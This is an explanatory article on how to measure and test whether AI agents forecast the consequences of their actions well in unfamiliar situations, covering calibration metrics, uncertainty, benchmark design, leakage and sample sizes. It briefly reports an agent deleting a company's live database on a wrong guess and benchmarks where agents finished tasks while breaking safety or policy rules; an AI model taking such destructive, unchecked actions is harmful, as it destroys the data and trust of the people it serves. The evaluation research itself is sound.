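# Can AI systems form calibrated expectations about consequences in situations they have never met?

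## What a calibrated expectation about consequences is

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in several steps, for instance by running commands on a computer or controlling a robot. A software agent acts through tool calls, which are single actions such as a shell command or a request to another program. To choose well among actions, an agent needs some expectation about their consequences, meaning what may happen and how likely each outcome is. Statisticians and weather forecasters have long had ways to check such expectations against events. These checks become harder to apply and interpret when an agent meets a situation unlike anything in its training.

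Suppose an agent is repairing a fault in the test copy of a company's software, which runs on a hosting platform the agent has not used before. Its next tool call would delete a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. The deletion will probably erase only the test data. But the live software that customers depend on may use the same volume, the backups may be on it too, and there may be no period in which someone can undo the deletion. The agent can't settle any of this from general knowledge of computers. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that on the hosting platform Railway, a deletion through the programming interface took effect at once until April 2026, while the same deletion through the dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours. Crane describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*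 how an agent acted that month on a wrong guess about a volume's scope and deleted a company's live database.

Suppose the agent assigns a 90% chance to losing only test data, 8% to an outage that someone can reverse, and 2% to permanent loss of live data. The forecast must specify a horizon, which is how many steps or how much time ahead it looks, since a missing record may be noticed only weeks later. Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts. If the live data survive this one deletion, that outcome is consistent with a 2% chance of permanent loss, but also with 0.01% or 20%.

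### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events given 20%, about 20% happen. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it for a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes. If the network picks the class $\hat{Y}$ with confidence $\hat{P}$, and $Y$ is the true class, perfect calibration means

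$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. This condition covers only the outcome with the highest probability. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) treats it as a weaker, more practical version of full calibration, which requires the probability of every class to match that class's frequency. The difference is large for consequences. An agent may give 90% to the outcome it considers most likely, and that outcome may occur 90% of the time, while the agent badly misjudges how the other 10% splits between a brief outage and permanent loss. Calibration matters most for the probability of the harmful outcome, which is usually small.

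The common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin $B_m$ between the average stated confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

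A perfect score on expected calibration error is zero. For forecasts of harm, the measure uses the share of actions that caused damage instead of the share of correct predictions. Guo and colleagues used it to show that the neural networks of 2017 were overconfident, but by 2021 this was no longer true of every family of networks. For high-risk uses, they also describe a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between the average forecast and the observed share in any one bin. Both measures depend on the choice of bins. With ten bins of equal width, every forecast below 10% lands in the same bin, including most forecasts of rare damage, so the average mixes forecasts of 0.1% with forecasts of 9%.

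Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. A standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action has a higher forecast probability of harm than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so dividing them all by ten ruins their calibration but doesn't change their AUROC.

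### The Brier score

The Brier score responds to both qualities in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_t$ and the outcome $y_t$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t - y_t)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Brier, at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score for judging weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version runs from 0 to 2, rather than from 0 to 1 like the version above.

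Under this score, a forecaster cannot gain by stating a probability other than the one they believe. If an event has true probability $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which simplifies to $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The second term does not depend on $p$, and the first is smallest when $p = q$, so honesty gives the best expected score. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

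Murphy showed in 1973 how to take the score apart, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Group the forecasts by their stated value. Let $n_k$ be the number of forecasts with the value $P_k$, let $o_k$ be the number of events that followed them, and let $\bar{o}$ be the overall rate of events. Then $B = \text{REL} - \text{RES} + \text{UNC}$, where

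$$\text{REL} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\left(\frac{o_k}{n_k} - P_k\right)^2, \quad \text{RES} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\left(\frac{o_k}{n_k} - \bar{o}\right)^2, \quad \text{UNC} = \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}).$$

Siegert's derivation explains the three terms by comparing the real forecaster with two imaginary ones. The first always states the overall rate, and its score is the uncertainty (UNC). The second takes the real forecasts and replaces each stated value with how often the event happened when that value was given. Reliability (REL) is how much worse the real forecaster scores than the second, so it measures miscalibration and zero is best, despite the name. Resolution (RES) is how much better the second scores than the first, and it is higher when the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

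### Calibrated on average and wrong where it matters

Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 actions a 2% chance of causing damage, and 20 of them do. The system is calibrated because the damage rate it predicted matches the observed rate, so its ECE and reliability term are both zero.

Of the 1,000 actions, however, 950 are of a familiar kind and 50 are not. Five of the familiar actions cause damage (0.5%), as do 15 of the unfamiliar ones (30%). The 2% forecast is therefore 15 times too low for the unfamiliar actions, which most need a warning. It implies 19 cases of damage in the familiar group instead of 5, and 1 in the unfamiliar group instead of 15. These errors cancel in the total, so the forecast looks calibrated when all the actions are pooled.

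The Brier score does little to reveal this. Always stating 2% gives a score of 0.0196, all of it from the uncertainty term, with reliability and resolution both at zero. A better system that gave each group its own rate would gain 0.0041 in resolution and score 0.0155. That is about a fifth lower, but so small a difference is easy to overlook on a scale from 0 to 1, and an evaluator who saw only the 0.0196 would have nothing to compare it with. The large squared errors come from the 20 damaging actions, which are too few to move the average far.

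A third system assigns a 0.1% risk to familiar actions and a 2% risk to unfamiliar ones. It correctly ranks the unfamiliar actions as more dangerous but understates their risk by a factor of 15.

| Forecast for familiar actions | Forecast for unfamiliar actions | Brier score | ECE (one bin per stated value) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.0196 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5% (the group's own rate) | 30% (the group's own rate) | 0.0155 | 0 | 0.86 |
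| 0.1% | 2% | 0.0194 | 0.018 | 0.86 |

The third system's Brier score is hardly better than that of a system that assigns 2% to everything. Its ECE is the worst of the three, and its AUROC equals that of the system that has both rates right. These scores are all correct, but none would point an evaluator to the 50 unfamiliar actions. That requires scoring those actions separately, and even then 15 cases out of 50 narrow the true rate only to between about 19% and 44%.

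The good calibration of the system that always predicts 2% also depends on the mix of actions. If it moves to a new platform where half of all actions are unfamiliar, and the rate of damage within each group stays the same, about 15% of its actions will cause damage while it still predicts 2%. The system itself hasn't changed. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a system's training or testing and those it now meets. A single input that comes from a different source than the training data is out-of-distribution. The definition of calibration always refers to some population of cases. In discussing methods for repairing calibration, Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. That assumption doesn't hold for an agent on a new platform.

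### Chance and missing knowledge

The agent faces two kinds of uncertainty about the deletion. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, such as a power failure halfway through, and it remains even for someone who knows how the world works. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing how the world works. For example, the live software either shares the volume or doesn't, but the agent doesn't know which. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, offers a test: anyone who knew the exact distribution of outcomes for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several outcomes remained possible.

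The line between uncertainty due to chance and uncertainty due to missing knowledge depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss. Most people attribute the result to chance, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that agents blur the line further because they can ask questions and look things up. For example, an agent can resolve an ambiguous instruction, which would otherwise look like irreducible uncertainty, by asking the user what they meant.

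Researchers do not agree on how to measure the epistemic part either. Suppose the agent has concluded that such a deletion either always destroys live data on this platform or never does, but cannot tell which. Kirchhof and colleagues work through a belief of this kind. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means the number of hypotheses still in play. A third definition measures how far the case lies from the training data, so the result could be high or low here, depending on what the system saw in training. A figure labelled "epistemic uncertainty" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

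*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty need not shrink as data from familiar situations accumulate, although textbooks usually say it does. The proof uses an example with two settings. All training data come from the old setting, where every label is a fair coin flip. In the new setting, the label equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance and then stays fixed. A forecaster who must predict the label in the new setting has one bit of uncertainty, which no amount of data from the old setting reduces but a single observation in the new setting removes. If a small fraction $\eta$ of the training data comes from the new setting, the forecaster needs on the order of $1/\eta$ examples before the uncertainty falls much.

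Unlike Young's two settings, real hosting platforms have a good deal in common, so experience with twenty of them is some evidence about the twenty-first. Young's construction therefore shows a limit on what familiar data can guarantee, but experiments are needed to find how close real situations come to that limit. The construction also shows why the agent's best remedy may be to read the platform's documentation. A minute of reading would settle the question of the shared volume, which a million deletions elsewhere might leave open.

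In this construction, an honest forecaster gives the first label in a new setting a 50% chance of being 1. Repeating the query in that setting always gives the same label, so 50% is wrong for that setting alone. The forecast is calibrated only across many such settings, each met for the first time, about half of which have the label 1. Anyone who claims that an agent is calibrated in unfamiliar situations therefore has to specify which collection of situations they mean.

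### Two questions for the evidence

The practical use for these forecasts is a gate, a rule that allows an action, blocks it, or escalates it (hands the decision to someone else, usually a person) before the agent carries it out. A gate can work without probabilities. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's own built-in agent stages all destructive operations for the user to review. That is simple, but the user has to review every deletion, including the harmless ones. A gate that uses forecasts stops only the actions whose chance of damage looks too high. Its miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it stops.

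Anyone deciding whether to rely on such a gate needs to know whether the forecasts stay calibrated in unfamiliar situations and whether they are good enough for deciding which actions go ahead. These questions can have different answers. The system that forecasts 0.1% and 2% is badly miscalibrated on unfamiliar actions, but its ranking of them is still useful. A gate that escalates its 50 highest forecasts out of 1,000 stops 15 of the 20 harmful actions and only 35 of the 980 harmless ones, a miss rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. With the same forecasts, a gate that escalates everything above 5% would stop nothing, because no forecast is that high.

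A system can be well calibrated and still not distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. If it gives each of the 50 unfamiliar actions a 30% chance of causing harm, and 15 of them do, it is calibrated on those actions. But because the forecasts are identical, its gate must stop all 50 or none. Whether preventing 15 cases of damage justifies 35 needless interruptions depends on how severe the damage is and how disruptive the interruptions are, which the forecasts don't measure.

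## Defining the forecast and building a fair test of unfamiliar situations

No one can check a forecast against events unless it specifies an action, an outcome, a time horizon and an alternative. "Deleting this volume is risky" specifies only the action. "If the agent deletes this volume now, the company will permanently lose customer data within 30 days" adds an outcome and a horizon. The alternative is what would happen if the agent did something else, such as reading the documentation first or asking its user. The forecast needs one because, if the disk is already failing, the company may lose the data whatever the agent does.

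Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of 120 papers with experiments of its own, write this comparison as an "intervention advantage":

$$A_i(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{do}(i), h_t] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h_t]$$

Here $h_t$ is the history of the run up to step $t$, $U$ is the value of the final result, and $i$ is an intervention such as stopping the agent. The choice of intervention depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as its probability. Opening the wrong file and emailing the wrong person may be equally likely, but only the first is easy to reverse.

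The forecast must also specify whether it predicts the outcome of one step or of the whole run. Suppose a run succeeds only if both of its steps succeed, and each step succeeds half the time. A forecast of 50% for each step is calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 25% for the run, which is correct if the steps are independent. But if one hidden fact makes both steps succeed or both fail, the run succeeds 50% of the time. If the fact that makes the first step succeed makes the second fail, the run never succeeds.

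### Success and harm are different outcomes

An agent can finish its task and do damage on the way. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark that plants risks in the work of office-type agents, recorded 4,461 unsafe runs, and in 4,344 of them (97%) the agent still completed its task. The published totals imply that agents completed about 86% of the safe runs. Completed runs were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe than uncompleted ones, so even an accurate forecast of task completion would have predicted safety poorly.

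In *SafeStage* (2026), robots also completed the task while breaking a safety requirement in 23.9% of all runs. Automatic scoring can hide such cases. *NOMOS* (2026) found policy violations in 52 of 239 retail customer-service runs that a benchmark had scored as passes. A test of harm forecasts therefore needs to record harm separately from task success, for example by having someone check a list of forbidden changes after every run.

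### Five ways a situation can be new

An agent may do well with one kind of novelty and badly with another, so a test has to state which kind it covers.

| What is new | Example | Test design | How answers can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date | A platform changes its rules after the model's training ended | Score forecasts of events after the training cutoff | The stated cutoff is wrong, or a search tool returns later pages |
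| The environment | A hosting platform the agent has never used | Hold out whole platforms, not single tasks | The training data include the platform's manual or the test itself |
| The action | A command the agent has never issued | Remove every use of one command from training, then ask for its effects | The same command appears under another name |
| The combination | Shared volumes and automatic backups, each familiar, now together | Train on each part alone, test on the pair | The pair occurs somewhere in the training text |
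| The causal mechanism | Deletions that were reversible now take effect at once | Run the same action in two worlds that differ in one rule | A file name or error message gives away the changed rule |

Leakage is best understood when it involves dates. Benchmarks such as SciPredict, on scientific experiments, and ForecastBench, on world events, test forecasts on events after the model's training data ends. Many evaluators instead ask a model about past events as if they had not happened yet. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes how the answers can get in through the training text or through searches whose date filters fail to exclude later pages. Telling the model to ignore what it learned later doesn't work, because a model can't reliably tell when it learned something.

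The usual check compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, and treats better scores on the earlier questions as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied the same logic to five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. No answer could have leaked, yet four of the five models failed the check, because a model legitimately knows more about the period close to its cutoff. They also prove that scores alone cannot distinguish this effect from leakage.

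Even faint leakage matters. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction $w$ of the way towards the true outcome, the error is $(1-w)$ times what it would be without leakage, and the squared error is $(1-w)^2$ times as large. With $w = 0.5$, the squared error falls by 75%, compared with 100% if the model had memorised the answer. To measure the effect, an evaluator can look for a sudden jump in error exactly at a known training cutoff, or compare the model with a second one whose training data contains none of the answers.

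A common test of new environments is the "unseen" part of ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores. But ALFWorld dates from 2021, so a recent language model's training data may include material about it. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) kept all 167 of their test environments out of a small model's training data. This prevents exact copies from appearing in both sets, but environments made by the same generator can still share templates.

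New actions and combinations are harder to test because outsiders can't search a commercial model's training data for every earlier use. They can instead invent commands and rules and keep them private, so that these can't have been in the training data. But the invented rules may be unlike those of any real platform.

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) comes close to the table's design for testing new mechanisms. It replays the same action in two simulated worlds that differ in a single policy fact, such as whether someone has given approval. Actions change both worlds according to the same rules, so this tests sensitivity to a changed fact. Changing one of those rules instead would test a new mechanism.

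### Outcomes that nobody observed

If a gate blocks an action, nobody learns whether the action would have caused harm. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail decisions. Once a judge detains a defendant, nobody can see whether that person would have returned to court. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same problem with small loans. The records showed whether borrowers had repaid loans that the loan officers approved and an AI system would have refused. There was no repayment data for loans that the system would have approved but the officers refused, because those loans were never made.

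Records from the present gate therefore make it easy to evaluate a stricter gate, but not a looser one. Suppose the present gate allowed 900 of 1,000 actions, and 9 of those caused damage. A new gate would allow the same 900 plus 50 that the present gate blocked. Any number of those 50 might cause damage, so the new gate's damage rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 6.2%, and more records of the same kind won't narrow that range.

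D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that can narrow it. If a trial randomly assigns cases to two live rules, each rule reveals some outcomes that the other would have hidden. Another option is to ask experts what would have happened, as *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does for patients whose treatment left their recovery unknown. This means scoring the forecasts against educated guesses. Lin and colleagues advise evaluators to correct for the selection or switch the gate off during the test.

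Switching the gate off is acceptable only where the agent can't damage anything real, such as in a sandbox, an isolated copy of real software. The software's own code runs there, so the direct effect of a command is usually right, but the surroundings are artificial. A sandbox can show that a command deletes a volume, but not whether the live software uses that volume, which is what matters most in the example. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) acknowledges that its simulated environments don't fully reproduce ambiguity, unreliable tools or the pressure to finish a job. It proposes moving in stages, from simulated tool failures to staging copies of real applications and then to monitored real work in which a person approves the consequential actions.

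To emulate a tool, a language model reads the agent's command and writes what the tool would have returned, without running any real software. Liu and colleagues tested seven leading language models on this task, with extended reasoning switched off. Each model received the current state, the command and the tool's code, and had to predict the new state exactly. The models were right in 99–100% of cases where nothing changed, but in only 10–23% of cases where the command changed something. The test was strict, counting even a wrong guess at an unpredictable clock time as an error, but the models also regularly missed side effects. For four of the models, the reply shown to the agent was still exactly right in 50–64% of the cases where the command changed at least three values and the predicted state was wrong.

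An emulator that misses side effects makes harmful actions look harmless, so the measured harm rate is too low. Emulation can also produce false alarms. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of the emulator ToolEmu could confirm that 68.8% of the failures it identified were real risks. Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models similarly.

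Developers can check an emulator against records of the real system, where these exist. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared 14 simulated tools with 50 recorded interactions with the real workplace app Lark, half of which were failures. Before each comparison, the simulator was set to the state in which the recording began. This kind of check covers only actions that someone has already taken in the real system, so it leaves out most of the dangerous ones.

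### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose each trial causes harm with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no harm in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" for side effects that did not appear in clinical trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. Under the exact formula in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, a bound of 1 in 100 requires 299 trials without harm, and a bound of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000. One harmful trial raises the requirement for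 1 in 1,000 to about 4,700.

The bound also assumes that the evaluator notices every harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for harms. If the evaluator notices only half of all harms, the bound doubles to about $6/n$.

Testing an agent in new situations is hard mainly because the trials must be independent draws from the situations it will meet. If a single fact about an unfamiliar platform determines the outcome of every deletion there, 3,000 deletions on that platform amount to one trial. Showing that the damage rate across unfamiliar platforms is at most 1 in 1,000 could then take about 3,000 different platforms, each new to the agent. There aren't that many, and a platform can't be reused as an unfamiliar one if the agent remembers its first attempt there.

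Published results often leave the number of independent trials unclear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that some developers count tasks, each with up to 30 attempts, and that a reported 0% without a denominator may not mean zero events. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), by contrast, reports 0 false detections in 20 components and derives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false detection rate. It states that this limit guarantees nothing for kinds of component outside the test.

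One partial substitute for so many trials is to split the risk into two parts. The chance of harm through a given failure is the chance of the failure times the chance that it leads to harm, and *R-BED* treats these separately. If 299 trials produce no failures, and safeguards contain all of another 299 deliberately triggered failures, each chance is below 1% with 95% confidence. Their product is then below 1 in 10,000 after about 600 trials instead of 30,000, although the confidence in both bounds together may fall to 90%. The triggered failures must resemble real ones, and the first 299 trials must still represent the new situations. The failure rates of two safeguards tested separately can't be multiplied in this way unless their failures are independent. If one fails 10% of the time and the other 20%, both might fail together in anything from 0% to 10% of cases, while multiplying gives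 2%.

A test that better separates safe systems from unsafe ones also helps. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift belief between a given harm rate and half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, a clean run of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at that rate as at the lower one, which is hardly any evidence. But if a skilled attack draws harm from 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones, one failed attack is as informative as about 4,400 clean ordinary prompts. These percentages are illustrative, and evaluators would first have to establish the real ones for a new kind of situation.

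### Scores that mislead

Lin and colleagues sort research on agents' uncertainty by the source of the uncertainty, the method of estimating it, and the stage of the agent's work. They add three sources to chance and missing knowledge: unreliable tools and environments, errors that build up over a run, and mistakes passed on by other agents. In their protocol, the agent states at each step the probability that the whole run will succeed. Their measure, TC-ECE, is the calibration error of all these estimates pooled.

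Early and late errors can cancel in that total, so the protocol also reports the average forecast minus the actual success rate at each step. It adds the Brier score and AUROC, and compares the agent with a simple formula whose only input is the number of steps that have passed.

Much of the error cancelled out when the steps were pooled. The open model Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions that required several searches, with a pooled error of 0.125. Its stated chance of success was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Recalibration, which adjusts the stated probabilities to match observed frequencies, cut the pooled error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly (72% against 66%), but its pooled error was twice as large, and it was overconfident at every step.

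Two smaller open models attempted ALFWorld chores with a limit of 50 steps:

| Model and forecast | TC-ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, stated probability | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.549 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, step counter | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, stated probability | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalibrated | below 0.001 | 0.098 | 0.498 |
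| Llama-3.1-8B, step counter | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

The recalibrated Llama forecast has the lowest calibration error of the six, but it is useless for choosing between runs because it gives nearly every checkpoint the same 11% chance of success. Before recalibration, Llama usually gave failed runs a higher chance of success than successful ones (AUROC 0.293).

The step counter does well because failing runs continue towards the limit while successful ones end early. It must not use the run's final length, which partly reveals whether the run succeeded. On the search questions, adding the final length raised the counter's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645. The counter's advantage depends on the task. Gemini's stated probabilities ranked its runs better than the counter did.

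These are forecasts of success, so they don't measure whether an agent foresees harm, but they do show how early a warning would have to come. In ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first error came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama, and both models stated about 85% confidence in that action. In roughly six out of ten of these runs the agent later recovered the lost progress, but at most one in ten succeeded, because repairing the damage used up too many of the 50 steps.

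## Estimating uncertainty inside a neural network and recognising unfamiliar inputs

A neural network that predicts the outcome of an action can compute probabilities without stating them in words. Developers can also compare the forecasts of several networks, or test whether an input resembles the training data. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from image classifiers, because researchers can blur or cloud a photograph in steps and still know its correct label. Nobody has a comparable scale for how strange a tool call is, so results on images are only indirect evidence about agents.

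### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier gives each possible outcome $k$ a raw score $z_k$, known as a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Temperature scaling, the most common way to recalibrate a network, first divides every score by the same number $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

With $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher $T$ moves the probabilities closer together. If "no damage" has a score of 4 and "damage" a score of 0, the ordinary softmax gives damage a 1.8% chance, while $T = 2$ gives it 12%. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) explains that developers choose the $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood on labelled examples. This is a proper scoring rule that penalises giving a low probability to what happened.

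Temperature scaling divides all scores by one positive number, which never changes which outcome is most likely. If there are only two outcomes, it doesn't change the order of the cases either, so AUROC stays the same. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) makes the general point that temperature scaling cannot create a signal that the network lacks.

A single temperature also cannot correct forecasts that are wrong by different amounts. The system in the earlier example gives familiar actions a 0.1% risk and unfamiliar ones 2%, when the true rates are 0.5% and 30%. Fitting $T$ on familiar actions gives about 1.3, which corrects the familiar forecasts but raises the unfamiliar ones only to 4.8%. Correcting the unfamiliar forecasts takes a temperature of about 4.6, which would raise the forecast for familiar actions to 18%. According to *Bridging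 Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), developers can't choose the right temperature without labelled cases from the new setting.

Another option is to give more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) lists two conditions for this. A given input must lead to each outcome with the same probability as before, and the old data must cover the new inputs. A new hosting platform can violate both. Conformal prediction, which produces sets of outcomes that contain the true one at a guaranteed rate, depends on similar conditions.

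### Comparing several networks

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design and training data, which differ only in the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The ensemble's forecast is the average of its members' probabilities. Researchers hope the members' predictions will differ where the data leave room for different answers.

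Training several networks takes a lot of computation, but dropout sampling can produce a spread of forecasts from a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. If developers leave it on afterwards and run the same input many times, each run gives a slightly different forecast. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared this with another approximation of the same quantity on images of handwritten digits. The two estimates were correlated, but the dropout estimate was about ten times larger, so the size of the estimate depends heavily on the method.

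Evidential networks need only one network and one run. In the usual version for classifiers, the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \geq 0$ for each of $K$ outcomes. With $S = \sum_k (e_k + 1)$, the forecast for outcome $k$ is $(e_k+1)/S$, and the uncertainty due to missing evidence is $K/S$. For two outcomes, evidence of 0 and 0 gives a forecast of 50% with an uncertainty of 1, while evidence of 49 and 49 gives the same forecast with an uncertainty of 0.02. This distinction would be useful to a gate, but the training data contain only outcomes, not the correct amount of evidence. Young cites a proof by Bengs and colleagues that minimising a loss does not reward faithful estimates of the uncertainty due to missing evidence.

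With an ensemble or dropout, researchers usually split the uncertainty using entropy. For an event with probability $p$, the entropy is $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. It is 1 bit at 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. For $M$ networks with forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average $\bar{p}$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric part}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic part}}$$

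Here $I$ is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of network, which is how much someone would expect to learn about the outcome by finding out which network is right. If all the networks give the same forecast, $I$ is zero.

| Three forecasts of harm | Average | Total entropy (bits) | Aleatoric part | Disagreement ($I$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
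| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Suppose three networks in an ensemble each forecast the probability that an action will cause damage. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have the same average as three forecasts of 0.5, but their disagreement suggests that someone could find out more before acting. Three forecasts of 0.01 suggest that the risk is low and there is little left to learn. If such actions actually cause damage 30% of the time, all three forecasts are too low by a factor of 30, but the disagreement is still zero. Ensemble members can easily share an error like this because they learned from the same data.

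### Calibration under shift

Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that calibration on familiar data had become worse as networks became more accurate, and that temperature scaling was often the most effective remedy. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared many methods on data that differed from the training data. They found that recalibration after training fell short on such data, while some methods that average over several models did surprisingly well.

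Newer networks behave differently. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three recent image models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older designs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then distorted the photographs in 19 ways, such as fog and blur, at five levels of severity, and added two sets of new, undistorted photographs.

On ordinary photographs, the recent models were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an error of 0.038. As the distortions grew, the older models became more overconfident, but the calibration error of the recent ones fell. On ImageNet-V2, a new sample of photographs collected in the same way as the original, the error fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent models and rose by 0.016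 to 0.051 for the older ones.

The improvement comes partly from two errors that cancel: shift raises a model's confidence relative to its accuracy, and the recent models started with too little confidence. Recalibration on ordinary photographs corrects this underconfidence, so it no longer offsets the effect of shift. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary photographs from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's error by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. Three more elaborate methods also made EVA worse at these levels. Recalibration still helped the older ResNet and Vision Transformer when they were tested on the two sets of different photographs.

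The recent models' robustness did not carry over to medicine. Hekler and colleagues adapted ConvNeXt, BEiT and two older designs to medical images and distorted a set of skin photographs. Calibration error rose with classification error for every model. The researchers therefore attribute the earlier robustness to training on vast numbers of similar images. If so, a distorted photograph of a dog was still fairly familiar to these models, and their good calibration on such images is weak evidence that they would be well calibrated in truly new situations.

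In a larger study, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them under natural shifts such as new hospitals, scanners and regions. Some models started from random weights and others from foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt. The adapted foundation models were better calibrated on both familiar and shifted images, and a further test indicated that this was due to their earlier training, not their size. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than their members, and ensembles of adapted foundation models did best overall.

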